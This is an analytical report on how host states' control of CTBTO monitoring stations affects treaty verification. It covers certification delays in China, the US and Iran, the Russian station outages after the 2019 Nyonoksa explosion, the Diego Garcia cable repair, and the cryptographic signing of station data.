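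The policy changed in August 2013, six months after North Korea's third nuclear test. Zerbo, who had taken office days earlier, travelled to Beijing and met Zhang Yulin, a deputy minister of defence. They agreed that China would begin providing data as a first formal step towards certification, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to share blast detection data with Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation*. Chinese station managers received technical training in September, and on 1 January 2014 the CTBTO began receiving data from what it called key stations.

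In the newspaper article, an analyst who had worked with the CTBTO said China had been reluctant because it had no legal duty before the treaty takes effect, a point Ryabkov later made for Russia. The article adds that China had been especially wary of sharing radionuclide data. To explain the change, Xu Guangyu, of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, argued that a more active role would help restrain North Korea and put pressure on the United States to ratify.

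The legal argument explains why China was free to withhold data, but not why it chose to. The United States had not ratified the treaty either, yet it had a certified station in Nevada by about 2000. Concern about radionuclide data is a better explanation, because air samples can reveal much about a country's nuclear activities besides testing. Yet the first Chinese station to be certified, in December 2016, was the radionuclide station at Lanzhou. By then China had either lost this concern or found acceptable terms.

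Four more stations received certificates in 2017: the radionuclide stations at Guangzhou and Beijing and the primary seismic arrays at Hailar and Lanzhou. According to CTBTO's *2017*, they filled important gaps in regional coverage. Data from the two seismic arrays reach Vienna through a separate part of the network at China's national data centre in Beijing, so the government remained part of the transmission route.

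China's commitment to certify all 12 facilities was only political, although Arms Control Association's *Five Chinese Test Detection Stations Certified* calls the country "treaty-bound" to do so. CTBTO's *Remarkable progress* reports that in early 2018 Foreign Minister Wang Yi promised Zerbo further certifications. On the same trip, Zerbo visited an observatory in Beijing whose auxiliary seismic station was still uncertified.

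The next certificate came more than seven years later, in 2025. It went to the Kunming infrasound station, which the CTBTO had expected to be installed about a decade earlier. Floyd presented it during a visit that October. He also attended a ceremony to launch the certification of the auxiliary stations near Shanghai and in Xi'an, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2025). The table combines these announcements with the station statuses in the CTBTO's *Country Profiles* as of mid-2026.

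| Facility | Place | Type | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN21 | Lanzhou | Radionuclide | Certified December 2016 |
| RN22 | Guangzhou | Radionuclide | Certified September 2017 |
| PS12 | Hailar | Primary seismic | Certified November 2017 |
| PS13 | Lanzhou | Primary seismic | Certified November 2017 |
| RN20 | Beijing | Radionuclide | Certified December 2017 |
| IS16 | Kunming | Infrasound | Certified 2025 |
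| AS22 | Sheshan, near Shanghai | Auxiliary seismic | Installed; certification began October 2025 |
| AS23 | Xi'an | Auxiliary seismic | Installed; certification began October 2025 |
| AS20 | Baijiatuan, Beijing | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| AS21 | Kunming | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| IS15 | Beijing | Infrasound | Under construction |
| RL6 | Beijing | Laboratory | Planned |

China has not publicly explained the gap after 2017. In October 2025 a foreign ministry spokesman said that China had "steadily advanced preparations" for its obligations (Global Times, *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime*, 2025). The pandemic must account for part of the gap, because certification requires a site visit and China was largely closed to foreign visitors from 2020 until early 2023. It does not explain the delay in 2018 and 2019, or in the roughly two years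 after the border reopened.

China's four auxiliary stations are the strongest evidence of stalling. All were complete by January 2014, and more than 12 years later none had a certificate. The Secretariat has no general backlog with this type of station, since only seven were installed and waiting for certificates at the end of 2025, including these four. Lack of money isn't a convincing explanation for the delay, because China was building an infrasound station and running two large seismic arrays.

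Indifference may explain more than hostility does. Auxiliary stations send data only on request, so governments and the Secretariat have reason to deal with primary stations first. China has also cooperated at more important stations, which a government determined to keep the CTBTO out would be unlikely to do. In 2025 Secretariat staff or contractors made maintenance visits to the radionuclide stations at Lanzhou and Guangzhou, and work was under way to renew both primary seismic arrays.

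The military's role suggests that the decisions were nevertheless political. Civilian agencies, including disease control centres and a radiation monitoring centre, operate the Chinese stations for which the CTBTO names an operator. But Zerbo negotiated the flow of data with a deputy defence minister and later discussed certification with generals from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Progress also tended to coincide with visits by the head of the CTBTO, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials like to save good news for such occasions.

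In practice, China refused to connect its stations until 2013, and it has since been a slow but mostly cooperative host. It changed course without ratifying the treaty or concluding a facility agreement. The Secretariat, which had no way to make China move faster, won its cooperation through patient diplomacy at a time when China had its own reasons to agree.

### The last American station

At the end of 2025 the CTBTO listed two infrasound stations as under construction, almost certainly IS15 in Beijing and IS54, a US station in Antarctica. Both had the same listed status, although IS15 was in a capital city and IS54 could be reached only by sea.

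The Protocol lists IS54 at Siple Station, 75.5 degrees south. The United States eventually built it at Palmer Station, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula and roughly 1,400 kilometres from the listed coordinates. The university team that did the work spent several years preparing. It sent about eight tons of equipment, including more than three tons of batteries, to the Falkland Islands, and a polar cargo vessel carried the equipment on from there. The team crossed the Drake Passage from Ushuaia in a 77-foot sailing boat.

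Power was a particular problem because fuel is hard to deliver to the site. The engineers chose solar panels and batteries, so the station had to run on half the power of other IMS sites. They installed the station in 20 days in March 2026.

The terrain therefore explains much of the difficulty, and the American record makes deliberate obstruction very unlikely. The same team operates 21 other IMS stations, and IS54 was certified seven months after installation, while the Chinese auxiliary stations have waited more than 12 years for certification after being installed. But the terrain doesn't explain all of the 30 years since the treaty opened for signature. The United States keeps three research stations in Antarctica and could surely have found a boat earlier with more urgency, so low priority can delay a station even in a willing state.

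### The delays compared

The next table includes the hosts with the most instructive delays. China, Pakistan, the United States and the four entries that India left blank account for 12 of the 28 stations without a certificate at the end of 2025. Iran accounts for another four if its stations have made no progress since CTBTO (2019) listed their status. The table's counts of assigned stations come from the lists in the Protocol and exclude laboratories.

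| Host | Stations assigned | Certified | Reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | None; four entries left blank | 0 | Refusal, as part of its rejection of the treaty |
| Pakistan | 2 | 0 | Outside the treaty; probably waiting for India |
| China | 11 | 6 | Withheld data until 2013; slow certification since, especially of auxiliary stations |
| Iran | 5 | 1 in March 2019 | Unclear; distrust and export restrictions are both plausible |
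| United States | 38 | All, since October 2026 | Remote Antarctic site and low priority |
| France | 16 | All, since November 2020 | Last site in deep forest; started late |

Iran's delay is the hardest of these to explain. By March 2019 its primary seismic station had been certified and two auxiliary stations had been installed, but an infrasound and a radionuclide station were only planned. The certified station, PS21, is near the village of Charan, 45 kilometres from Tehran, according to CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified*. Iran was thus once willing to complete a station close to its capital.

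There are signs of distrust. Reuters reported an Iranian official's suggestion that a new CTBTO seismic station in neighbouring Turkmenistan was there to spy on Iran. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* records Israel's complaint in 2025 that other countries in the Middle East were making too little progress on their stations and that some stations provided no data. Israel is not a neutral source, although the Secretariat had certified all three Israeli facilities by 2019.

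But Iran's distrust may not be the full explanation. Financial Tribune's *Iran's Nuclear Activities Not Being Monitored by CTBTO* notes that American law restricts exports to Iran of equipment with possible military uses. This could delay sensors or communications gear even if Tehran wanted them. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether the Secretariat had offered equipment it could legally deliver and whether Iran had accepted it. Export rules are a weaker explanation for PS21, which already had its equipment and certificate. Yet during Donald Trump's first term, a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry said that the CTBTO had no active monitoring equipment in the country and received no information from it.

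## Stopping the flow of data

A certified station can still stop transmitting. Iran's PS21 must have sent data to Vienna to earn its certificate, so if the Iranian spokesman was right, the flow stopped later. Neither the date nor the cause appears to be public. Iran may have disconnected the station, or a part that American export rules made hard to replace may have failed. The CTBTO could offer repairs and whatever equipment it can legally deliver, but Iran has no facility agreement that would oblige it to accept them.

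A dead sensor, a failed link and a deliberate disconnection look much the same from Vienna at first, because each leaves a gap in the data. How suspicious a gap is depends a good deal on how often stations fail for ordinary reasons.

### How much of the data arrives

The Secretariat measures the flow by data availability, and it has tightened what counts as usable data. *Operation of International Monitoring System Network* (Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues, 2015) reports that since 2013 the measure has excluded seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data if they were recorded without input from the sensor or if the signal never changes. A station with a broken seismometer can still send data, which a simple count would include. Radionuclide data count only after analysts in Vienna have reviewed and categorized them.

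The CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers* (2013) puts the required level at 98 per cent for stations in general, while the CTBTO's *Fifth workshop on ims operation and maintenance, 3 to 9 october 2015* gives 95 to 98 per cent, depending on the type of station. The lower figure presumably applies to radionuclide stations. They produce one complete measurement a day, so losing a single sample removes more than 3 per cent of a month's data.

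The treaty does not contain this figure, though both pages describe it as a treaty requirement. It more likely comes from the technical specifications that government experts drew up for each technology in April 1997. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) recommended that the Commission adopt these specifications and include them in the operating manuals. The first Conference of the treaty's parties has to approve the manuals, and it cannot meet until the treaty is in force. A host that falls below 98 per cent today therefore misses a technical standard but does not break a treaty rule.

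The table compares the average availability of certified stations in 2014, as Nikolova and colleagues reported it, with the 2024 figures from the CTBTO.

| Network | 2014 (per cent) | 2024 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 95.7 | 87.8 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 86.1 | 84.1 |
| Hydroacoustic | 88.8 | 84.5 |
| Infrasound | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| Radionuclide, particles | 83.0 | 95.5 |
| Radionuclide, noble gases | 75.1 | 87.3 |

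In 2024, four of the six networks fell well short of the CTBTO's own standard, infrasound narrowly missed 98 per cent, and only the particle samplers met their presumed requirement. The CTBTO nonetheless calls these levels high. The decline of the primary seismic network is the most worrying change, since its stations are the main means of detecting underground tests. Losing 12 per cent of their data is equivalent to losing five or six of the 45 certified stations for the whole year.

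Old equipment is probably a large part of the reason. In 2025 replacement projects were under way at 11 primary seismic stations, and the CTBTO warned that it could not keep running equipment past its useful life. The same year it made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were close to failing, including stations in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain as well as in China and Russia. Most of these governments have no apparent reason to hide anything from the network, so a station that stops sending data is not in itself suspicious.

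The international links cause relatively little of the data loss. In 2025 the CTBTO's communications network was available 96.6 per cent of the time, against a target of 99.5 per cent, but the CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations. Excluding those stations, availability was 99.6 per cent. Most interruptions therefore seem to begin at the station, where the host is in charge, although these figures may miss some faults in networks that governments run themselves.

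### What a yearly average leaves out

A government that wants to hide one event needs only a short gap in the data. A station that sends nothing for seven days and works perfectly for the rest of the year has an annual availability of 98.1 per cent, which meets even the strictest requirement of 98 per cent. A 95 per cent requirement would allow 18 days. A station that drops out for half an hour every day has an availability of 97.9 per cent and fails the 98 per cent requirement, although it would seldom miss anything important.

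The network average is even less informative. If four radionuclide stations in a network of 73 stopped for ten days, the network would lose 40 of its 26,645 station-days that year, which would lower the annual average by 0.15 percentage points. A drop that small would be indistinguishable from the effect of ordinary repairs.

Judging whether a gap mattered requires knowing which stations the signal would have reached and whether they were working then. Member states can check this because they receive the data and can see what is missing, but the public mostly gets averages.

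The technology also affects how easily a host can use a gap. Seismic waves from an explosion pass a station within minutes, so a host would have to cut the data in advance, which is possible for a planned test but not for an accident. Even then, stations in other countries would still record the waves from the test. Radioactive material drifts with the wind and may take days to reach a station, so officials could have time to learn of an accident, check the weather forecast and decide whether to cut the data.

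### Russia in August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The defence ministry at first blamed liquid rocket fuel and said no harmful chemicals had escaped, according to VOA News' *Radiation Monitoring Stations Offline After Mysterious Russian Blast* (2019). But within hours, emergency officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a rise in radiation. The Russian weather service measured up to 16 times the usual level in parts of the city, according to DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019).

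Rosatom acknowledged on 10 August that the accident had involved "isotopic power sources". Webb writes that analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies concluded from satellite images and ship movements that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and that the Kremlin's spokesman appeared to confirm this on 21 August.

Also on 10 August, the CTBTO announced that four of its stations had detected an event that coincided with the explosion. Its radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov, the closest to the test site, stopped transmitting the same day. According to a simulation Zerbo later published, they stopped just before particles from the explosion were likely to arrive. Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) describes this timing.

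Two more stations, Zalesovo in southern Siberia and Bilibino in the far north-east, stopped sending data on 13 August. The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion* (2019) points out that the simulated plume reached Zalesovo that same day, while Bilibino was outside the mapped area. The Wall Street Journal made the outage public on 18 August. Zerbo told the newspaper that the operators had reported "communication and network issues" and that he was waiting to hear when they would restore the stations or the communication system.

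Two days later Zerbo announced that Bilibino and a fifth station, Peleduy in eastern Siberia, were working again. On the same day, Ryabkov told Interfax that transmission was voluntary.

Press accounts report two, four or five silent stations, largely because they describe different times. The first reports concerned Dubna and Kirov. On 19 August the CTBTO listed four stations, and Peleduy's silence became public only when Zerbo announced the station's return. DW then counted five. Webb's information fits five, since he writes that only two of Russia's seven working radionuclide stations were transmitting by 13 August and that two more had resumed by 20 August. Three were therefore still silent when Ryabkov spoke.

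| Station | Silent from | Simulated plume | Status on 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | Expected shortly afterwards | Silent |
| Kirov | 10 August | Expected shortly afterwards | Silent |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | Arrived on 13 August | Silent |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the map | Transmitting |
| Peleduy | 13 August or earlier | Not reported | Transmitting |

### Whether the missing measurements arrived later

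Zerbo announced on 20 August that Peleduy and Bilibino were "currently backfilling data", meaning that they were sending measurements stored during the outage. There seems to be no similar public statement about Dubna, Kirov or Zalesovo, the three stations with the best chance of detecting the plume, so it is not known whether they ever sent their stored data.

A failed link should delay the results without destroying them. As NKS's *The CTBT IMS radionuclide network* (2021) explains, a particle station draws air through a filter for 24 hours, lets the sample rest for 24 hours while short-lived natural radioactivity decays, and measures it for another 24, all on site. The resulting file is about 100 kilobytes, small enough for almost any connection. Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told DW that the Russian stations had probably continued to record without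 passing on the results. The backlog from Peleduy and Bilibino suggests she was right about at least those two.

The three-day cycle also limits what officials could have known. The measurement Dubna completed on 10 August would have covered air collected on 7 and 8 August. Nobody at the station could yet have had a complete measurement of air from 10 August. If officials stopped the data to hide the plume, they must have acted on a forecast.

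A host could deliver data late and incomplete without breaking the storage rules. The standard facility agreement requires a host to keep data and samples for only seven days, so a station that finished measuring a sample on 13 August could discard it after 20 August. A host that restored a link after two weeks would therefore no longer be obliged to have the earliest samples. The Russian agreement may set a different period, and a careful operator would presumably keep records for longer during an outage.

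### Chance, a common fault or an order

The simplest argument for a deliberate shutdown is that so many stations would hardly fail together by chance. Assume that each of the seven is out of service 5 per cent of the time and that their faults are independent. There are 35 ways to choose four stations from seven, so the probability that exactly four are down on a given day is

35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ ≈ 0.00019

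or about 0.02 per cent, one day in 5,300. For exactly five stations it is about 0.0006 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on how reliable the stations are. In 2014 the particle network lost 17 per cent of its data. Using that rate instead of 5 per cent makes the probability that exactly four stations are down about 90 times higher, at 1.7 per cent. Four simultaneous faults would then be unusual but not extraordinary.

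The assumption that stations fail independently is a bigger problem. Suppose several stations send their data through one national network or data centre, and this shared link fails 1 per cent of the time, silencing them all. Even if the stations themselves never broke down, four of them would be silent together about 1 per cent of the time, some 50 times as often as the first calculation suggests. We could then infer nothing from the number of silent stations about whether anyone had given an order.

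Such shared links exist. Eight signatories manage part of the CTBTO's communications network locally, although the CTBTO does not name them. Russia's explanation, "communication and network issues", is also consistent with the failure of a shared link. According to DW, the defence ministry runs the Russian stations, so a faulty software update or a contract dispute might stop several of them even if they don't share a cable.

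The low probability of independent faults therefore rules out only a series of unrelated breakdowns. Distinguishing a shared fault from an order to stop sending data requires evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

The dates fit an order better than a technical fault. A break in a single national link should cut off all the stations at once, but two kept transmitting, and the others stopped on at least two different days. A regional fault could explain the loss of Dubna and Kirov, which are both in European Russia, but could hardly explain why Zalesovo and Bilibino, at opposite ends of Siberia, stopped on the same day.

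The location of the stations that went down is weaker evidence than it first appears. Jeffrey Lewis, also of the James Martin Center, called the pattern "fairly suspicious" because the stations most likely to detect the plume were down. But five of the seven stations were down. If only Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo lay in the plume's path and the failures were random, there was a 29 per cent chance that all three would be among the five.

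The timing is harder to dismiss as coincidence. At 5 per cent downtime, a station is out of service for about 18 days a year, which could be two outages of nine days each. The chance that one of them begins within a particular three-day period is about 1.6 per cent. Even if a single fault stopped both Dubna and Kirov, Zalesovo would have needed a separate one, and both faults would have had to start just as the plume was due. The chance of that is roughly one in 3,700, or about one in 400 if outages were three times as frequent.

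These figures are rough, and the three-day window is partly arbitrary. Still, they make an innocent explanation hard to believe unless the stations were very unreliable. Someone who had put the chance of a deliberate shutdown after such an accident at a few per cent should now consider it the more likely explanation. The Secretariat has the stations' maintenance history and could make a much better calculation.

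Concealment explains Bilibino's outage less well. Officials had no obvious need to hide data from a station so far from the plume, so either it had a real fault or they stopped more stations than necessary. Peleduy may already have been down before the explosion. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) lists it among the stations that had equipment replaced and then had their certification reviewed that year, which can take a station out of service. If that is why Peleduy was down, its outage is not evidence of what happened after the explosion.

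Russia also had a motive. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who works closely with the CTBTO, told DW that the proportions of different isotopes can reveal what kind of nuclear accident has occurred. In this case, the proportions might have shown whether a small reactor or a simpler radioactive power source had exploded. In Zerbo's simulation, the plume stayed almost entirely over Russian territory, so stations abroad had little chance of collecting the same evidence.

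Russia also withheld information from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A 1986 convention requires its parties, including Russia, to notify the agency of nuclear accidents that threaten other countries. When the agency asked about Nyonoksa, Russia replied that the convention did not apply because the site was not a facility for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Webb also quotes the emergencies ministry as saying that radiation in the region was at its natural level. This shows that Russia did not want to discuss the accident with an international organization, but it doesn't prove that anyone interfered with the stations.

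Russian officials probably stopped the data from Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo deliberately. They may not have been thinking of the CTBTO in particular, because a general order to restrict communications from military-run sites after the accident could have had the same effect. Such an order would still have been a decision rather than a fault. For Bilibino and Peleduy, an ordinary failure or scheduled work is at least as likely as a deliberate stop.

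### How the CTBTO responded

Zerbo never accused Russia of switching anything off. He wrote of "technical problems experienced at two neighboring stations", said specialists were contacting their Russian colleagues, and on 20 August praised the operators for their "excellent cooperation". A spokeswoman repeated the Russian explanation without endorsing or rejecting it.

He was bolder in publishing the simulated plume. The message with the map also mentioned the two stations with problems, so readers could see that they lay in the plume's path. DW credits him with being among the first to connect the outage with the explosion. This evidently displeased Russia, which accused the CTBTO of meddling by sharing information with the public.

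Critics outside the organization were more direct. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, called the loss of data "a very odd coincidence" and said that Russia probably wanted to obscure the details of its missile engine. He did not consider that a legitimate reason to interrupt test-ban monitoring. His objection applies whether or not the explosion was a nuclear test. Other governments can rely on the network only if hosts transmit everything, because a host allowed to withhold data on accidents would also decide what counts as an accident.

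Lewis saw a benefit in the episode, remarking that making guilty parties act guilty is an underrated part of verification. He had a point, since the silence drew much more attention to Nyonoksa than a few unusual isotopes might have. But the silence could not replace the measurements, because other governments learned nothing from it about what had exploded, only that Russia probably had something to hide, which they already suspected.

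The Secretariat could do little else. It could call the operators, ask for the stored data, inform the members and examine results from other stations near the plume's path, which Zerbo said it was doing. It could also propose a visit, but the standard facility agreement requires consultations to begin at least 14 days before a team arrives. If the Secretariat had asked on the day Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, a team could have arrived no earlier than 24 August. The plume would have been gone by then, though the team might still have been able to check filters and station logs.

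The CTBTO had little financial influence over the operators. It pays many of them under fixed-price contracts and checks their monthly reports against an agreed maintenance plan. In 2019 it spent $19.6 million on such contracts for 181 facilities, or about $108,000 for each. Losing that much might matter to a university that runs a station, but it would have been unlikely to persuade a defence ministry to reveal the details of a new missile.

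### A cable break in the Indian Ocean

The longest well-documented interruption was almost certainly a technical failure. Hydroacoustic station HA08 is on Diego Garcia, a British territory in the Chagos Archipelago, but a CTBTO conference poster notes that the United States operates it. The station has two groups of three underwater microphones, one north of the island and one south. In March 2014 the northern cable broke 189 kilometres from shore, more than 1.5 kilometres deep. The cable carried both power and data, so the northern group, HA08 North, stopped sending data at once.

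The northern group sent no data for 12 years. The southern group continued to work, but the loss reduced coverage of the north central Indian Ocean, according to the U.S. Navy, whose oceanographers surveyed the damage.

In 2025 the CTBTO prepared for the repair by testing the equipment on the island, ordering a new section of cable and checking that a suitable ship was available. In 2026 the ship used a grapnel to cut the old cable and raise it on each side of the break. Nobody knew whether the microphones had survived, so the crew first connected the seaward end to test equipment on board and found that they had. Technicians then spliced in the new cable, and on 17 June data from HA08 North reached Vienna again, the CTBTO reports. The United States and Britain provided most of the support, with contributions from Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia.

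Several facts suggest an accident. The US Navy documented physical damage far out at sea, the southern group never stopped transmitting, and the microphones worked as soon as the crew restored their power. The operator also helped repair the station. If the United States or Britain had wanted to keep sounds from the northern Indian Ocean out of the network, they would have had no reason to help pay for a cable ship.

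Money and priorities probably explain most of the delay. Stations with underwater microphones are the most expensive in the network, according to another CTBTO poster, and half of HA08 was still working. In 2010, a tsunami destroyed HA03, a similar station on Chile's Robinson Crusoe Island. Rebuilding it took four years and cost more than $20 million, according to CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*. Mending one cable at Diego Garcia took three times as long as rebuilding all of HA03.

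The failure of HA08 North can't explain all of the missing hydroacoustic data. The network lost more than 15 per cent of its data in 2024. HA08 is one of eleven stations, so if all stations carry equal weight, it would account for only about 9 per cent even if the Secretariat had counted the whole station as lost. Other hydroacoustic stations must also have been out of service for part of the year.

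At Diego Garcia the CTBTO could investigate the damage, plan the repair, hire a ship and look for money because both governments wanted the station to work. If the same cable had broken off the coast of a less willing host, the CTBTO would have needed permission to survey the site and bring in a ship. If the host had refused, outsiders could not have told whether the cable had really broken or, if it had, whether the break was an accident.

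### Faults that a host can prolong

An outage can begin with a real fault and continue because the host allows it to. Lightning may destroy a power supply, and the replacement may then be held up in customs, as equipment for a new station can be. According to the CTBTO's 2019 report, the lack of facility agreements or similar arrangements caused "major delays" in maintaining some certified stations.

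In such a case, a government could keep its station offline without sabotaging it. It could blame the lightning, and the CTBTO would probably find it hard to prove that a customs delay was deliberate rather than due to understaffing.

This ambiguity particularly affects auxiliary seismic stations, whose hosts pay for routine operation. In 2025 the CTBTO worked to stabilize stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka and bought new equipment for others in Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines. Any of these countries might plausibly neglect a station for lack of money. If a host refused such help without giving a good reason, it would be much harder to believe that money was the only problem.

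The Secretariat also relies on operators to tell it what has gone wrong. It can examine some faults remotely, but when a station sends nothing, the first description of the problem usually comes from the host. The Secretariat made maintenance visits to 11 certified facilities in 2019 and 18 in 2025. It attributed the low number in 2019 to its continued reliance on operators, contractors and others.

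A host with a real fault can make its account much more credible by reporting the problem promptly, sharing its maintenance logs, admitting a repair team and sending the stored data once the link works again. The operators at Peleduy and Bilibino at least began to send their backlog. Russia could have answered much of the suspicion about Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo by publicly confirming that those stations had done the same.

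## Whether a host can falsify the data

Even if Russia had later sent the missing measurements from Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo, other governments would have wanted to know whether they were genuine. A host's control over a station puts at risk both the availability of the data (whether they arrive) and their integrity (whether they are what the sensor recorded). No technology can force a host to transmit, but cryptography can make it very hard to alter data undetected on the way to Vienna. This protection begins only where the station signs the data, so a host that wants to falsify them must act before that point or gain control of the signing.

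### How a station signs its data

The signing equipment at a station holds a private key, a long secret number. The Secretariat and the member states have the matching public key. The equipment computes a hash of the data, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters a single value. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, which it sends with the data. The recipient computes the hash again from the data received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. In practice, nobody can produce a matching signature without the private key or work out the private key from the public one.

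If the station and Vienna shared a secret key instead, the Secretariat could forge data too, and a host accused of testing could claim that the Secretariat had done so. With public keys, only the station can sign the data, but anyone can check the signature. Hosts therefore have their own reason to want signatures, which protect them against fabricated evidence. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, recommended public-key signatures for treaties with many parties.

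The private key sits in a tamper-resistant device that reports any attempt to interfere with the key, according to *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a seismology manual chapter written mostly by the organization's staff. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) adds that the equipment stands in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that registers when someone opens it. The station reports the state of the switch to Vienna.

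### One packet on its way to Vienna

A simple seismic station measures the ground's vertical, north-south and east-west movement. It takes at least 40 readings a second in each direction and sends them in packets of up to about ten seconds, so a ten-second packet contains at least 1,200 readings. In the current format, as Coyne and colleagues describe it, the station signs each direction's readings separately and then signs the whole packet, which also includes a sequence number.

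Suppose the packet passes through a computer whose owner wants to hide a small explosion and changes one vertical reading from 5,200 to 200. When the IDC computes the hash of the vertical readings, it no longer matches their signature. The signature on the whole packet fails too. The signatures for the other two directions still pass, which shows that the change is in the vertical readings. The owner cannot sign the altered data without the private key.

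According to Sandia, the IDC does not use data with failed signatures to detect events. An owner whose tampering makes a packet's signature fail therefore removes that packet from the analysis but does not get a false reading into it. Other countries' data centres can run the same check, so the IDC could not hide the failure.

Other ways of falsifying the data work no better. Crawford and Chadwick explain in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties* how a monitoring organization dealt with several of them. They do not name the organization, but their description fits the CTBTO closely.

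| Action on the way to Vienna | Result at the data centre |
|---|---|
| Change a reading | Signatures fail |
| Sign the changed packet with another key | No valid certificate exists for that key, so the check fails |
| Send an old packet again | Signatures fit, but information in the packet identifies it as a repeat |
| Delete the packet | A gap appears in the data |
| Hold the packet back | Signatures fit, but the data arrive late |

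A failed signature does not prove that anyone tampered with the data. For example, a station may have started using a new key before its certificate was ready. Crawford and Chadwick thought that human and technical errors might be a bigger threat to the system than malice. In about 2000, Herrington and colleagues called early efforts to get signatures working "problematic", partly because station operators and manufacturers lacked detailed specifications.

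### The relay through Beijing

Two Chinese arrays, at Hailar and Lanzhou, report through the national data centre in Beijing and have nine sensors each. According to CTBTO, the sensors' data go to a recording facility at the array and then to Beijing. Relaying data through a national data centre is not a sign of bad faith. The United States also did this with data from its Nevada station when Sandia tested the station for certification.

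If the station signs the data before they leave the array, nobody in Beijing can change them without invalidating the signatures. But the relay there lets the government read the data before Vienna receives them, because a signature does not encrypt anything. Staff at the relay can also delay or delete the data, and the government can cut off both arrays from that one place.

A host would have little time to falsify the data. At least 97 per cent of it should reach the IDC within five minutes of recording, so if a relay held everything back for ten minutes, none of its data would arrive on time. The host could instead use software to detect a strong local signal and delete only the packets that contain it. But the gap would then coincide with an event that stations elsewhere might have recorded, which would be more suspicious than a long outage.

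All this depends on where the data is signed. If the data centre in Beijing signed it, the signatures would show only that nothing had changed between Beijing and Vienna. The CTBTO's announcement of the arrays' certification does not make clear where signing takes place. But the general rule is that stations sign with their own keys, and they must meet the authentication requirements to be certified, so the data is much more likely to be signed before it reaches Beijing. Several national data centres do use the same CTBTO software that signs data at stations, but they may use it only to receive and forward data.

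### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a particular device signed the data, not that the ground moved as recorded. The *Guralp Systems CD1.1 User Manual*, from a manufacturer of seismic equipment, explains that the check ensures the data came from a specific digitizer, the device that turns a sensor's electrical signal into numbers. Cryptography does not protect the signal before it reaches the digitizer. An operator could replace the seismometer with a device that plays back a recording of quiet ground, and the station would sign the false data.

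The system's designers therefore wanted stations to sign data as close to the sensor as possible. Crawford and Chadwick report that this was impractical at some sites deep underground or underwater. The vault and its switch are meant to protect the data between the sensor and the point of signing, but the host's technicians have good reasons to open the vault. Scheduled maintenance sets off the same alert as a break-in, and the organization tells them apart by checking its published maintenance plans, so a host could use a scheduled visit as cover for tampering. A skilled technician could presumably also bypass the switch, since the host maintains it.

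A host could also make a sensor less sensitive. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, halving the recorded signal would lower that station's magnitude estimate by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. But if analysts averaged the estimates of ten stations, the average would fall by only 0.03. The station's recordings of background vibration would also suddenly halve in strength, which would be easy to notice.

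Calibration is the more direct check. The Secretariat can send a station a signed command to run a test signal through its sensor, and the response must be within 5 per cent of the correct amplitude. A host that stayed within this limit could shift the station's magnitude estimate by only about 0.02, which is too little to hide anything. However, the test covers only the sensor connected at the time, so a host that had substituted another sensor could reconnect the real one for the test.

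A visiting team can look for such tricks. Before a station is certified, engineers can also place a calibrated sensor beside the station's own and compare the recordings. Visits are much rarer after certification. At the 2025 rate of 18 maintenance visits a year, a team would reach each of the 307 certified facilities about once every 17 years.

### Who controls the keys

A signature is only as trustworthy as the way its key was created and registered. For this reason, Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed a separate system for managing keys. If a host could register any key it liked, it could keep a copy and sign invented data on an ordinary computer.

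Two safeguards are meant to prevent this. The device at the station generates the key pair internally and keeps the private key. A certificate authority run by the CTBTO receives the public key and issues a certificate linking it to that station. In the system that Crawford and Chadwick describe, a team on site also watched the device make the key and signed the message that carried the public key to the centre. A minimum number of officials there had to approve it, so that no one could register a key alone.

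The designers first considered a mathematical version of the same idea, in which several parties would each hold part of a key and a minimum number of them would have to cooperate to use it. They dropped it because no practical version existed for the signature method that many governments preferred. Those governments worried about exporting encryption technology, so they wanted a method that could sign data but not encrypt it.

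The observers matter because the certificate authority cannot tell from a public key alone whether someone has a copy of the private key. It is unclear whether independent observers still attend whenever a station generates a new key. In April 2026, CTBTO's three-day course *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught operators to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them. Hosts run the stations, so many of these operators probably work for the hosts.

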